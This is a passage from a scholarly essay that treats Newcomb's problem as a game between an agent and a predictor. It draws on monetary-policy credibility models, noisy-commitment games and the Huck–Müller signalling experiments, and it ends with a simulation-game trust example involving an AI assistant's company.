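Here *p* is the agent's estimate of how likely the being is to get a second move, and the being knows this estimate. *p* is not the probability that the forecast is right. As before, the being loses 1 if the final contents conflict with its announcement.

We can solve the game starting from the last step. If the being gets a second move, it fills the box for an agent who is certain to take only that box and leaves it empty for any other agent, since any other response would lower its payoff by 1. The agent can foresee this, so her expected payoffs at the second step are as follows.

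| | The being first filled the box | The being first left it empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | *R* | *pR* |
| She takes both boxes | *r* + (1 − *p*)*R* | *r* |

In each column, taking one box is better than taking both by *pR* − *r*. The first placement doesn't affect this comparison because, unless the being revises it, she keeps whatever it brings her whichever boxes she takes. She should therefore take one box if *p* is at least *r*/*R*, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. Randomising never helps her, because she loses the million when the being gets its second move, just as she would by taking both boxes, but collects the $1,000 only some of the time.

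That leaves the first step. The being knows *p*, so it can work out what the agent will do. It fills the box if *p* is at least 0.001 and leaves it empty if *p* is lower. The contents then match her choice, and the being has nothing to correct even if it gets a second move. (At exactly 0.001 the agent is indifferent, and Weber assumes that she takes one box.)

A small difference in belief can have a large effect on what the agent receives. If *p* is 0.0005, the chance of a second move adds $500 to the value of one-boxing, which is less than the $1,000 she would give up, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If *p* is 0.002, it adds $2,000, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In both cases the being's forecast is certain to be right, and she thinks a second move is very unlikely.

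In this model, the being's accuracy results from the game, whereas many earlier treatments assumed it. Weber extends his criticism of Brams to an early defence of one-boxing by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who had the being maximise its chance of being correct but took that chance as given.

Weber's game also shows how a predictor could build an impressive record without ever seeing anyone's choice. If it knows each person's *p*, it can forecast every choice correctly, even when some people one-box and others two-box. If it knows only that *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, it can fill the box for everyone, and its first placement will be right 99.9% of the time. But the even spread is a convenient assumption. Someone who believes the story as Nozick told it has a *p* of zero, and a predictor that met mostly such people would do better to leave the box empty.

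The being could also persuade more people to take one box by threatening a penalty. Weber imagines that the closed box may "explode" if the being gets a second move and finds that the agent has taken both boxes. Suppose the being fills the box for everyone and the agent's *p* is only 0.0001. The penalty must then be at least *r*/*p* − *R*, or $9 million, to stop her taking both. A lower *p* requires a larger penalty, and if *p* is zero no penalty can work, because she is sure it will never be imposed.

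### Agents who like or dislike risk

So far the agent has cared only about her average payoff in dollars. Now let *u*(*x*) be her utility from *x* dollars, with *u*(0) = 0. Her decision may then depend on whether she expects the being to have filled the box at the first step.

If she expects it to have left the box empty, one-boxing is worth *p* × *u*(*R*) and two-boxing is worth *u*(*r*). She takes one box if *p* is at least

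*q*₀ = *u*(*r*) / *u*(*R*).

If she expects the being to have filled the box, one-boxing gives her *u*(*R*) for certain. Two-boxing gives her *u*(*R* + *r*) if the being gets no second move and *u*(*r*) if it does. She takes one box if *u*(*R*) is at least (1 − *p*) × *u*(*R* + *r*) + *p* × *u*(*r*), and solving for *p* gives

*q*₁ = [*u*(*R* + *r*) − *u*(*R*)] / [*u*(*R* + *r*) − *u*(*r*)].

For a risk-neutral agent, both formulas reduce to *r*/*R*. An agent with *u*(*x*) = *x*² likes risk, since each additional dollar is worth more to her than the last. Her *q*₀ is 0.000001 and her *q*₁ is about 0.0020. The being has a problem if *p* lies between these two thresholds. If *p* = 0.001 and utility is scaled so that a million dollars is worth 1, her expected utilities are as follows.

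| | She expects a full box | She expects an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | 1 | 0.001 |
| She takes both boxes | 1.000999 | 0.000001 |

If she expects a full box, she takes both boxes, because another $1,000 on top of a million is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk to her. If she expects an empty box, she takes only that box, because $1,000 is worth very little to her compared with a small chance of a million. So neither filling the box nor leaving it empty is sure to match her choice, even though the being knows her utility function and her *p* exactly. The being could guarantee a match only by threatening to leave the box empty whatever she did, and that threat is not credible.

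Both sides could choose at random instead, if the being sees only which boxes she takes and cares only about matching them. With *p* = 0.001, there is an equilibrium in which the being fills the box half the time and she takes both boxes half the time, since each is then indifferent between the two options. The first placement is right half the time and the rare second move corrects any mistake, so the being's accuracy is 50.05%. In this equilibrium, the predictor does little better than chance, even though it wants to be right and fully knows the agent's preferences.

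The being has no such difficulty when *q*₁ is no greater than *q*₀. Some algebra shows that this is the case exactly when

*u*(*R* + *r*) − *u*(*R*) ≤ *u*(*r*) − *u*(0).

In other words, the extra $1,000 must be worth no more to someone who already has a million than to someone who has nothing. Anyone who dislikes risk meets this condition.

But there is a complication here too, because either placement can match an agent's choice, provided that she expects that placement. Take an agent with *u*(*x*) = √*x*, for whom *q*₀ is about 0.032 and *q*₁ about 0.0005, and let *p* be 0.01. If she expects a full box, she takes only that one, because she does not want to risk the million. If she expects an empty box, she takes both, because she prefers a certain $1,000 to a 1% chance of a million.

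Weber states that the equilibrium is unique in cases of this kind and selects the one with the full box, but the one with the empty box seems to pass the same tests. The agent cannot see the first placement, so the being could not change her choice by unexpectedly filling the box and would only risk a mismatch. The being would also fill the box if it got a second move and found that she had taken one box, so it makes no threat that it would not carry out. The being's utility and information are the same in both equilibria, but the agent gets $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. To predict which will occur, we also need to know what the two players expect of each other.

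### Would a machine do instead?

Weber's objection to a machine was about the being's motives, not the agent's choice. If a machine took over the being's second move, a risk-neutral agent would still make the same choice, because her threshold of 0.001 depends only on the two rewards.

The replacement does matter for the agent who likes risk. Suppose a machine always fills the box at first and, with a probability of 0.001, adjusts it later to match her choice. The agent with *u*(*x*) = *x*² should then take both boxes. A player that cares about accuracy, however, would not keep filling the box for someone who takes both. It would start leaving the box empty, she would expect this and take only the closed box, and the player would then want to fill it again. Her problem therefore has a simple solution against the machine but not against the player, even though the two behave identically at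 the last step.

### Is there a second move at all?

Many philosophers would reject Weber's third step. Wolpert and Benford hold, as does Neal, that the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts first, which rules out even a small chance of a later move. If we accept this order of events, *p* is zero, and under Weber's model the player should take both boxes.

Weber can reply that *p* describes what the agent believes, and that the agent need not be certain of everything she is told about the boxes. A doubt of one in a thousand is enough to make one-boxing worthwhile, and such a doubt about a being with extraordinary powers would not be strange.

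The risk that the being might alter the closed box's contents seems to be a good reason for some people to take one box, but it is probably not why most one-boxers do so. If the box were made of welded steel and kept in a guarded vault until after the agent had chosen, people who took one box only because of that risk should now take both, while those who did so because the being is so good at forecasting would have no reason to change their minds. Weber's model therefore explains one-boxing as a precaution against interference, but the original dispute is about whether to take one box when nobody can interfere.

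A more general objection is that Newcomb's problem is not a game in the usual sense, because players in a game choose separately, whereas the predictor's response depends on the agent's choice. The accuracy payoff gives the predictor a motive to predict correctly, but it cannot create that dependence. In the first solution above, the predictor prefers to be right, but the contents of the box would stay the same if the agent changed their mind.

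Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) describes a case in which the order of moves depends on the agent's choice. About half the time, the predictor has already acted on its forecast when the agent chooses. Otherwise it waits to see what she takes, then puts the million in the closed box if and only if she took that box alone. If the case had no further details, *p* would be 1/2, and Weber's risk-neutral agent would clearly take one box.

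But there is also a Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of forecasting both the agent and the predictor. It tells her that the predictor will act after her if she takes both boxes, and has already acted if she takes only one. So *p* now depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think that her choice will determine the contents, which is a reason to take only one. If she expects to take only one, she should think the contents are already settled, which is a reason to take both. Bostrom points out that someone who counts only the effects of her choice will keep switching between the two.

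We can find the point where the two reasons balance. Let *c* be the probability she gives to taking one box, and suppose that she trusts the Metapredictor completely. The predictor then acts after her with probability 1 − *c*, so the causal advantage of one-boxing is

(1 − *c*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

This is zero when *c* is 0.999. If she is more confident than that of taking one box, she prefers to take both, and if she is less confident, she prefers to take one. At 0.999, her probability of a late move is 0.001, which is Weber's threshold again. His model takes that probability as given, but here she cannot know it until she has some idea of what she will do.

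### When a government is the one predicted

Economists met much the same problem in public policy. People have to guess what a government will do before they sign contracts or build houses, and the government acts afterwards. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that economic planning is therefore a game against people who anticipate policy, and that a government that always does what is best at the time may get worse results than one bound by a rule.

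In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain. But if people do build there, the government's best response is to protect the houses with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the flood protection. If the government could guarantee that it would never build levees, nobody would live on the plain and no protection would be needed.

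The government's best plan in this example is time-inconsistent: it is the best plan to adopt at the start, but the government would want to abandon it later, even if nothing unexpected had happened. Kydland and Prescott point out that this can happen even when the policymaker takes full account of the future. By the time the policy takes effect, people have already acted on their forecasts of it, so the policymaker has no reason to count the effect of those forecasts.

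Their main example is inflation. In our terms, the government is the agent, because the public forecasts its choice, and the public is the predictor. Let *i* be the inflation that the government chooses and *e* the inflation that the public expects. The government wants to minimise the loss

*i*²/2 − *b* × (*i* − *e*),

where *b* is a positive number. This is the formula that Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, use, with one of its constants set to 1. The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises faster as inflation gets higher. The second is the benefit of surprising people. Unexpected inflation can reduce unemployment for a time, and it also lowers the real value of what the government owes. In 1981, when the US public debt was around $1 trillion, an extra 1% of unexpected inflation would have reduced its real value by about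 $10 billion.

The public needs a utility function too. Let its payoff be minus the squared error, −(*i* − *e*)², which rewards a near miss more than a wild guess, unlike a payoff of 1 for an exact forecast and 0 for any other. The public's best response is to expect the average of the inflation rates it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the government tossed a coin between 0% and 4%, for instance, the public would expect 2%. Economists usually assume such forecasts, called rational expectations, directly, but here the public makes them because they maximise its expected payoff.

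We can solve this game in two ways, as we did with Newcomb's problem. If the public must forecast before seeing what the government will do, the government takes *e* as given. Raising inflation slightly changes its loss by *i* − *b* per unit, so the loss is lowest at *i* = *b*, whatever the public expects. The public works this out and expects *b*. The forecast is correct, and the government's loss is *b*²/2.

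If the government can commit in advance, the public sees the commitment and expects exactly the inflation the government has promised. Barro also notes in *Reputation and monetary policy* that expected and actual inflation are then equal, so the surprise term disappears. The remaining loss is *i*²/2, so the government does best to choose zero inflation, which reduces the loss to zero.

If *b* is 4 and inflation is measured in per cent, the government's losses are as follows (lower is better for the government).

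| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Government chooses 4% | −8 | 8 |

For either forecast, the government's loss is 8 lower if it chooses 4% inflation instead of 0%. But if the forecast will be correct, the government's loss is 0 with 0% inflation and 8 with 4%. Choosing 4% is therefore like taking both boxes, and a public that expects 0% is like a predictor that has filled the closed box. The public's forecast is perfect with or without a commitment, so economists could not tell from its accuracy alone whether the government was bound by a rule.

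Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, had presented the government's position as an application of Newcomb's problem, and Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". According to Weber, Broome explained the likeness by ranking four results of monetary policy:

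- best: the government expands the money supply unexpectedly, and employment rises
- second: it does not expand the money supply, nobody expected it to, and nothing changes
- third: it expands the money supply as expected, and the result is inflation
- worst: people expect an expansion that does not come, and there is a recession

The losses of −8, 0, 8 and 16 in the table fall in the same order.

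The economic case differs from Newcomb's because the government can sometimes act before the prediction, for instance by passing a law that limits what it may do later. Newcomb's agent can't do this if she first hears of the boxes when they are already in front of her. An economist can therefore recommend commitment without deciding whether Newcomb's agent should take one box or two. Once a government has made a binding commitment, it has no choice left to make. If it can't make one, it should choose 4%, according to the dominance argument.

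People also care about more than forecasting well. Barro and Gordon assume that the government's loss reflects the preferences of a typical private person, so people would be better off if they and the government could all settle on zero inflation. But a worker who expected 0% when the government was going to choose 4% would accept too low a wage, and would not lower inflation by doing so. People forecast 4% because it is their best response, even though they would all prefer zero inflation.

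### A mechanical public

Before Kydland and Prescott, economists often assumed that the public forecast inflation by applying a fixed rule to past prices. We can use a simple example to test whether it matters if we treat the predictor as a rule or a player. Suppose people always expect this year's inflation to equal last year's. The government knows this, and it discounts future losses by a factor *d* per year.

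An extra unit of inflation this year brings a benefit of *b* because it surprises people. It also raises their forecast for next year, which costs the government *b* then, or *db* in this year's terms. The government's best choice is therefore

*i* = *b* × (1 − *d*).

If *b* is 4 and *d* is 0.9, the government chooses 0.4% inflation without any commitment, because higher inflation now would make people harder to surprise next year. If the public instead works out the government's incentives afresh each year, inflation is 4%.

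Kydland and Prescott thought the mechanical rule hard to defend. If a new government cared more about unemployment than the old one, people would expect higher inflation at once, before inflation had risen. The argument does not require people to forecast policy perfectly, because even partial foresight undermines a plan that relies on the mechanical rule. A rule that fits people's past forecasts may stop fitting them when the government changes its policy, which is when the government most needs to know how people will respond.

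But a public can pay attention to the past without being mechanical. Barro and Gordon describe a public that trusts the government to keep inflation at an announced rate, *k*, as long as last year's inflation was what people expected. If the government breaks its word, people expect inflation of *b* for one year and then trust it again. We can work out which promises the government would keep if we assume, for simplicity, that *b* and *d* never change.

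If people expect *k*, the government does best to cheat by choosing *b*. Compared with keeping its promise, this lowers its loss for the year by (*b* − *k*)²/2. The next year, people expect *b*, the government chooses *b*, and its loss is higher than under the promise by (*b*² − *k*²)/2, which it multiplies by *d*. It keeps its promise if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which requires

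*k* ≥ *b* × (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*).

With *b* = 4 and *d* = 0.9, the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is about 0.21%. A promise of 0% would fail, because the government would gain 8 by cheating this year and lose only 7.2 the next. With *d* = 0.5, the lowest credible promise rises to about 1.33%.

The public's forecasts in this account are correct every year, so its way of forecasting is a best response as well as a rule. Barro and Gordon note other equilibria, in which people withhold their trust for longer or shorter periods. There is also one in which nobody ever trusts the government, everyone expects 4% inflation every year, and the government produces it.

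## Predictors that make mistakes

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor sees only a signal of the agent's choice, which reads either "one box" or "both boxes" and is wrong with probability *e*, whichever she chooses. If *e* is 0, the predictor in effect observes the choice, and if *e* is 1/2, the signal carries no information about it. Between these values, a predictor modelled as a rule and one modelled as a player can behave very differently, even when *e* is tiny.

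### Obeying the signal

The simplest response rule is for the predictor to follow the signal, filling the closed box after a one-box signal and leaving it empty after a both-boxes signal. The signal then serves as the forecast. If the agent treats the signal as depending on her choice, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when 1 − 2*e* is at least 0.001. This is equivalent to an accuracy of at least 50.05%, the cutoff that Gardner's readers found.

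If *e* is 0.01, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The 1% error lowers the one-boxer's expected payoff by $10,000 compared with a perfect signal, but she still has no reason to switch.

### Interpreting the signal

If the predictor is a player with the accuracy payoff, then in equilibrium it has correct beliefs about the agent's strategy. Before any signal arrives, it therefore knows how likely she is to take both boxes. It can then combine this probability with the signal.

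Whenever the agent's strategy is pure, the predictor ignores its signal. If the predictor is certain that she will take one box, it dismisses a both-boxes signal as an error, since signals are sometimes wrong, and fills the box. If it is certain that she will take both, it dismisses a one-box signal and leaves the box empty.

One-boxing for certain therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the predictor would fill the box whatever the signal, and the agent could then gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Two-boxing for certain can be part of one, because the predictor would leave the box empty whatever the signal, and the agent would lose $1,000 by taking only the closed box. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is two-boxing with an empty box, as when the predictor sees nothing. This holds even if the signal is wrong only once in a billion times. The argument fails at *e* = 0, because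 the predictor can't then attribute an unexpected signal to error.

The result comes from economics. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether a player who moves first still benefits from commitment if the second player observes the move imperfectly. He found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage. His example was a firm that commits to a large output so that a rival will produce less. If the rival already knows what the firm will produce, it learns nothing from a noisy report of the firm's output, so the firm can't influence the rival by producing a different amount.

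Bagwell's example is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) analyses a version in which the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's move and 0 otherwise, which is the accuracy payoff. The leader's four payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and 1, which are the agent's payoffs in Newcomb's table if the million is worth 2 and the thousand is worth 1.

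### Two mixed equilibria

The agent can also randomise. Let *q* again be the probability that she takes both boxes, and suppose the predictor knows *q* but not the outcome of her random choice. If *e* is 0.01, a both-boxes signal should affect the predictor's opinion as follows.

| Probability of two-boxing before the signal | Probability after a both-boxes signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
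| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% |

If *q* is below 1%, the signal is more likely to be wrong than right, so the predictor fills the box anyway. By the same reasoning, it leaves the box empty whatever the signal if *q* is above 99%. It follows the signal only if *q* is between *e* and 1 − *e*.

But in equilibrium *q* cannot lie strictly between these limits, because the predictor would follow its signal and the agent should then take one box for certain. Nor can *q* lie below *e*, because the predictor would always fill the box and she should then take both. The remaining possibilities are the two limits, where the predictor is indifferent after one of the signals and can randomise, and two-boxing for certain.

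For the agent to randomise, she must be indifferent too. Let *x* be the probability that the predictor fills the box after a one-box signal and *y* the probability that it does so after a both-boxes signal. By taking one box instead of two, she raises the chance of a one-box signal from *e* to 1 − *e*, and so raises the chance of a full box by (1 − 2*e*) × (*x* − *y*). This must be worth exactly the $1,000 she gives up, so

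*x* − *y* = 0.001 / (1 − 2*e*),

or about 0.00102 when *e* is 0.01.

In the equilibrium that is better for the agent, *q* is 0.01. The predictor always fills the box after a one-box signal and fills it 99.898% of the time after a both-boxes signal. In the worse equilibrium, *q* is 0.99. The predictor never fills the box after a both-boxes signal and fills it 0.102% of the time after a one-box signal. The table compares these two equilibria with the pure equilibrium and with one-boxing against the fixed rule.

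| | Agent expects | Predictor is right | Box is full if she takes one | Box is full if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, agent one-boxes | $990,000 | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Player, *q* = 0.01 | $999,990 | 99% | 99.999% | 99.899% |
| Player, *q* = 0.99 | $1,010 | 99% | 0.101% | 0.001% |
| Player, *q* = 1 | $1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The better equilibrium and the fixed rule have the same overall accuracy. In the equilibrium, the predictor is indifferent after a both-boxes signal, so it is as accurate as if it always filled the box. A predictor that always filled the box would be right whenever she took one box, which is 99% of the time.

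The errors are distributed very differently, however. The rule is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The player in the better equilibrium is almost never wrong about one-boxers, but it is right about only one two-boxer in a thousand, so nearly everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. The predictor in Newcomb's story is reliable whichever choice the agent makes. This player clearly isn't, even though it is right 99% of the time overall.

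This difference remains even as the signal becomes more accurate. As *e* approaches 0, the agent's probability of two-boxing also approaches 0 and her expected payoff approaches $1,000,000, as in the commitment outcome. But the predictor's chance of filling the box after a both-boxes signal approaches 99.9%, whereas under Newcomb's rule it is 0%.

At the other extreme, the formula for *x* − *y* has a solution only if 1 − 2*e* is at least 0.001, so the mixed equilibria exist down to an accuracy of 50.05%. One-boxing against the fixed rule has the same cutoff. The cutoff is higher in Bagwell's example because the prizes are smaller. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for Bagwell's payoffs and found one with a high probability of commitment as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate.

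### Which equilibrium should the players expect?

Bagwell knew of the mixed equilibria in his example but based his conclusion on the pure one. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) challenge that choice in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. They show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small, and they see no good reason to consider only pure strategies. They also propose a theory for choosing among equilibria, combining elements of earlier theories by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, that selects this mixed equilibrium. The corresponding equilibrium in Newcomb's problem is the one worth $999,990.

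A similar result holds for larger groups of leaders and followers. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, adding a little noise approximately preserves at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game. So commitment is less fragile than the pure-strategy result suggests, at least in terms of what can happen in equilibrium.

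It is unclear whether players would reach the favourable equilibrium, which is the mixed one. In the pure equilibrium, each side does strictly worse by changing its strategy, but in the mixed one the agent is indifferent between her two acts, so she has no incentive to keep her chance of two-boxing at 1%. If she drops it to zero, she loses nothing at first, but the predictor then has reason to ignore its signals, which gives her reason to take both boxes.

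Oechssler and Schlag studied what happens when large populations of leaders and followers gradually change their behaviour in response to payoffs. Under a broad class of such processes, play that starts near the pure equilibrium converges to it, and the range of starting points from which this happens does not shrink to nothing as the noise goes to zero. Under the standard replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, play that starts near the mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome can circle that equilibrium without reaching it. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean that when two-boxers become rare, predictors stop heeding their signals, which makes two-boxing profitable. Two-boxing then spreads until predictors start heeding their signals again, and two-boxers become rare again. Play does converge to the mixed equilibrium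 under a slightly different version of the dynamic.

Oechssler and Schlag also considered finite populations in which individuals occasionally switch strategies at random. If these switches are very rare and the population is larger than 1/*e*, play is almost always at the pure equilibrium in the long run. For *e* = 0.01, that means more than 100 individuals. This threshold makes sense because in a smaller population a single two-boxer is more than 1% of the total, which is enough to make the signal worth obeying. The only process that led uniquely to the commitment outcome was one in which an infinite population continuously moves towards best responses, and they thought the information it requires was somewhat unrealistic.

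Mistakes by the agent can restore the value of commitment. Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Brigitte Adolph, who added errors in carrying out a strategy to the errors in observing it. Suppose that 2% of the time the agent accidentally makes the opposite choice from the one she intended. Even if the predictor knows her intention, the probability that she takes both boxes is then between 2% and 98%. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a signal that she will take both boxes is right 67% of the time even when she intends to take one. The predictor should therefore follow the signal whatever she intends, and she should intend to take one box. One-boxing is then the only equilibrium intention, and the predictor follows the signal because doing so is in its interest. This result depends on the agent making mistakes more often than the signal is wrong.

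*The Fragility of Commitment* reports a related effect in games where the follower pays a small cost to observe the leader. Commitment loses its value if the players are fully rational, but regains it if they choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best.

### Envelopes and numbered chips

In early 1998, Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin (*Perfect versus imperfect observability*, 1998). A first mover chose left or right. A second mover received a signal of that choice and then also chose left or right. The payoffs in Deutschmarks were as follows, with the first mover's listed first.

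| | Second mover: left | Second mover: right |
|---|---|---|
| First mover: left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| First mover: right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

This game also has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The first mover gets 1.60 more by going right, whatever the second mover does, and 3.20 more if the second mover goes left. The second mover always gets 1.60 more by matching the first mover's choice. So the first mover is like the agent, and going left is like one-boxing. The second mover is like a predictor with the accuracy payoff, and going left is like filling the box. The students saw only letters and amounts of money, and nothing about prediction.

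In the noisy versions, each first mover wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters wrote the wrong choice on the outside of the envelope if the chip was number 100 in the 1% noise version, or 91 to 100 with 10% noise. The second mover read this signal, wrote down a decision and only then opened the envelope. Three versions lasted five rounds each, with 40 students in each version, and nobody met the same opponent twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

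The next table shows how many first movers went left, the equivalent of taking one box.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% noise | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% noise, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, everyone goes right in the noisy games. Inexperienced players came fairly close to this when the noise was 10%, but they moved away from it as they learned. In the ten-round session, all eight first movers who went right in the first round switched to left in the second, although four of them had just earned the maximum of 6.40. With 1% noise, more first movers ended up on the left than with no noise. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the noiseless game grew bored and tried something different.

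Second movers used their signals. In the noisy games, fewer than 8% of them went right after a left signal, about the same share as among second movers who saw an actual left move. First movers learned that a left move would usually produce a left response, and chose accordingly.

The evidence for the mixed equilibrium is weaker. This equilibrium predicts that first movers go left 99% of the time with 1% noise and 90% of the time with 10% noise. In the final round, 19 of 20 and 9 of 11 did so, which is statistically compatible with the prediction, but the samples are too small to rule out many alternatives. The equilibrium also predicts that after a right signal, second movers go left about 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10% noise. Over all rounds, they did so in 4 of 18 cases and 10 of 84 cases, which looks more like following the signal than like the equilibrium mixture.

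Yet obeying the signal was also profitable. In every round of the noisy games except one, the proportion of first movers who went right was above the signal's error rate but too low to make a left signal unreliable. (In the exception, 1 of 11 went right when the noise was 10%.) In all the other rounds, a second mover who knew these proportions and wanted to earn as much as possible would have obeyed the signal. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether the students were following a rule or best-responding to the people they actually faced.

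The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), used four signal qualities and again found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. But *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) summarises that experiment and reports that play converged to the no-commitment equilibrium when the noise was high.

Müller, one of the experimenters, wrote a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, that bears on the dispute about the order of moves in Newcomb's problem. Müller concludes that the first movers kept their advantage because the signal was good, not because the second movers knew who had moved first.

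All these players had only two options. Hildenbrand (2010) surveys the experiments in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* and calls the commitment prediction nearly perfect in the two-option games. But when each player in a noisy game had twenty options, the results largely resembled those of ordinary market experiments with many options, where players seldom reach the commitment outcome even without noise. Newcomb's problem has two options, so the results with many options may matter less here than for firms.

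### When the predictor knows that it has no information

So far, the predictor has been unable to tell a wrong signal from a right one. A predictor could also fail by receiving no signal, and know that it has received none. Suppose it sees the agent's choice with probability *w* and otherwise sees a blank.

One-boxing is now an equilibrium in pure strategies even if *w* is only 0.01. If the predictor sees the agent's choice, it matches that choice. If it sees a blank, it fills the box because it expects her to take one box. Her calculation is the same as with Weber's chance of a second move, so one-boxing earns her at least as much as two-boxing as long as *w* is at least 0.001.

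A predictor that is blind 99% of the time can thus support one-boxing in pure strategies, while one whose signal is right 99% of the time cannot. If the blind predictor does see her take both boxes, it knows the observation is correct. A noisy predictor can always treat evidence that she has changed her mind as an error in its signal.

Fischer and colleagues tested blank signals in a bargaining game. A first mover demanded part of 100 units, and a second mover either saw the demand and accepted or rejected it, or made their own demand without seeing it. If the two demands came to more than 100, both players got nothing. In theory, the first demand should rise from 52.63 when the chance of being seen is 10% to 90.91 when it is 90%. The average first demand rose only from 50.32 to 58.61. When an equal split is available and the other side can punish greed, people seem to exploit their visibility,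 but far less than the theory predicts.

### Binding the predictor to its signal

A defender of the simple story can reply that Newcomb's predictor is supposed to follow its signal. Perhaps it is a scanner wired to the box, or an official instructed to act on every report. The agent then faces the fixed rule and should take one box for an expected $990,000, provided that she treats the signal as depending on her choice.

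But a predictor bound in this way does not always maximise the accuracy payoff. Against someone who is certain to take one box, it leaves the box empty 1% of the time, although it would never be wrong if it always filled the box. A predictor that cared only about accuracy would not ask to be bound, because it is right 99% of the time when bound to the signal, and when free it is right 99% of the time in either mixed equilibrium and 100% of the time in the pure one. The agent, however, would gain from binding the predictor if the alternative is the pure equilibrium.

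Weighting the predictor's two kinds of error differently does not solve the problem. Suppose that giving the million to a two-boxer is 999 times as bad for the predictor as withholding it from a one-boxer. A predictor that is certain the agent will take one box still prefers to fill the box after a both-boxes signal, because it is certain that the signal is wrong. A payoff for doing what the signal indicates would make following the signal a best response, but this again writes the rule into the utility function.

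A better repair is to change what the predictor believes. A predictor rewarded for accuracy should follow a 99% accurate signal if it thinks the probability of two-boxing is between 1% and 99%. Of Gardner's 126 correspondents who chose an option, 37 (29%) would take both boxes. A predictor that knew only this about the person in front of it should follow any signal more than 71% accurate. It would have a utility function and reasonable beliefs, and it would be choosing a best response. It would lack only the separate knowledge of this agent's strategy that the equilibrium argument assumed.

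That gap in its knowledge would matter less if everyone kept making the same choice. If the 29% learned that the predictor obeyed its signal and switched to one box, two-boxers would eventually fall below 1% of the population. A predictor that updated its beliefs would then start to ignore both-boxes signals, and two-boxing would again earn more than one-boxing. The predictor would keep obeying its signal only if it were slow to notice the change or were actually bound to obey.

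It could also last if enough people refused to switch. Suppose 5% of the population take both boxes on principle, the rest take one, and the predictor knows these proportions but can't identify individuals except through the signal. A both-boxes signal is then correct about 84% of the time, so the predictor acts on it. Everyone who treats the signal as depending on their choice does best to take one box, and the predictor's beliefs are correct. Something like this happened in the last three rounds of Huck and Müller's ten-round session, when the same two of the eleven first movers went right every time. They said they found this less risky, and their choice gave the second movers a reason to keep trusting the signal.

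## Predictors that choose whether to predict

So far the predictor has received its information without effort, but forecasting usually takes effort, and a utility-maximising player will forecast only if the expected benefit outweighs that effort. Kovařík and colleagues make this decision part of what they call a simulation game. They take any two-player game and give one player the extra option of simulating the other perfectly, which lowers her payoff by *c*. If she simulates, she learns exactly what the other player will do and best-responds. Otherwise she chooses one of her ordinary actions. The other player does not know whether she has simulated. In our terms, the player who can simulate is the predictor and the other player is the agent.

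### What a look is worth

If *c* is negative, the predictor receives a payment for looking. She then always looks, because she can best-respond to whatever the agent does and also collect the payment. The agent knows that she will see its action and best-respond, so it acts as a leader and the result is a commitment outcome. If *c* is zero, she may sometimes have no reason to look, and other equilibria can survive.

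If *c* exceeds the difference between the best result she could get and the result she can guarantee herself without simulating, she never simulates, because playing safe is better. The equilibria are then those of the original game.

Between these extremes, her decision depends on the value of the information, which is her expected utility if she sees each action before responding, minus her expected utility from the best single response chosen without looking. She never looks if this value is below *c* and always looks if it is above *c*. A predictor that looks only some of the time must therefore value the information at exactly *c*.

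The agent's behaviour determines the value of a forecast. If the agent is certain to do one thing, and the predictor knows this, she learns nothing new by simulating the agent. So if a predictor sometimes gives up utility to get a forecast, the agent must be randomising.

### Trusting an assistant

The main example in Kovařík and colleagues is about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, they split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble could instruct the assistant to take everything. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

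| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble does better by defecting if there is any chance that Alice will trust it. Alice therefore walks out in every equilibrium, and both get nothing.

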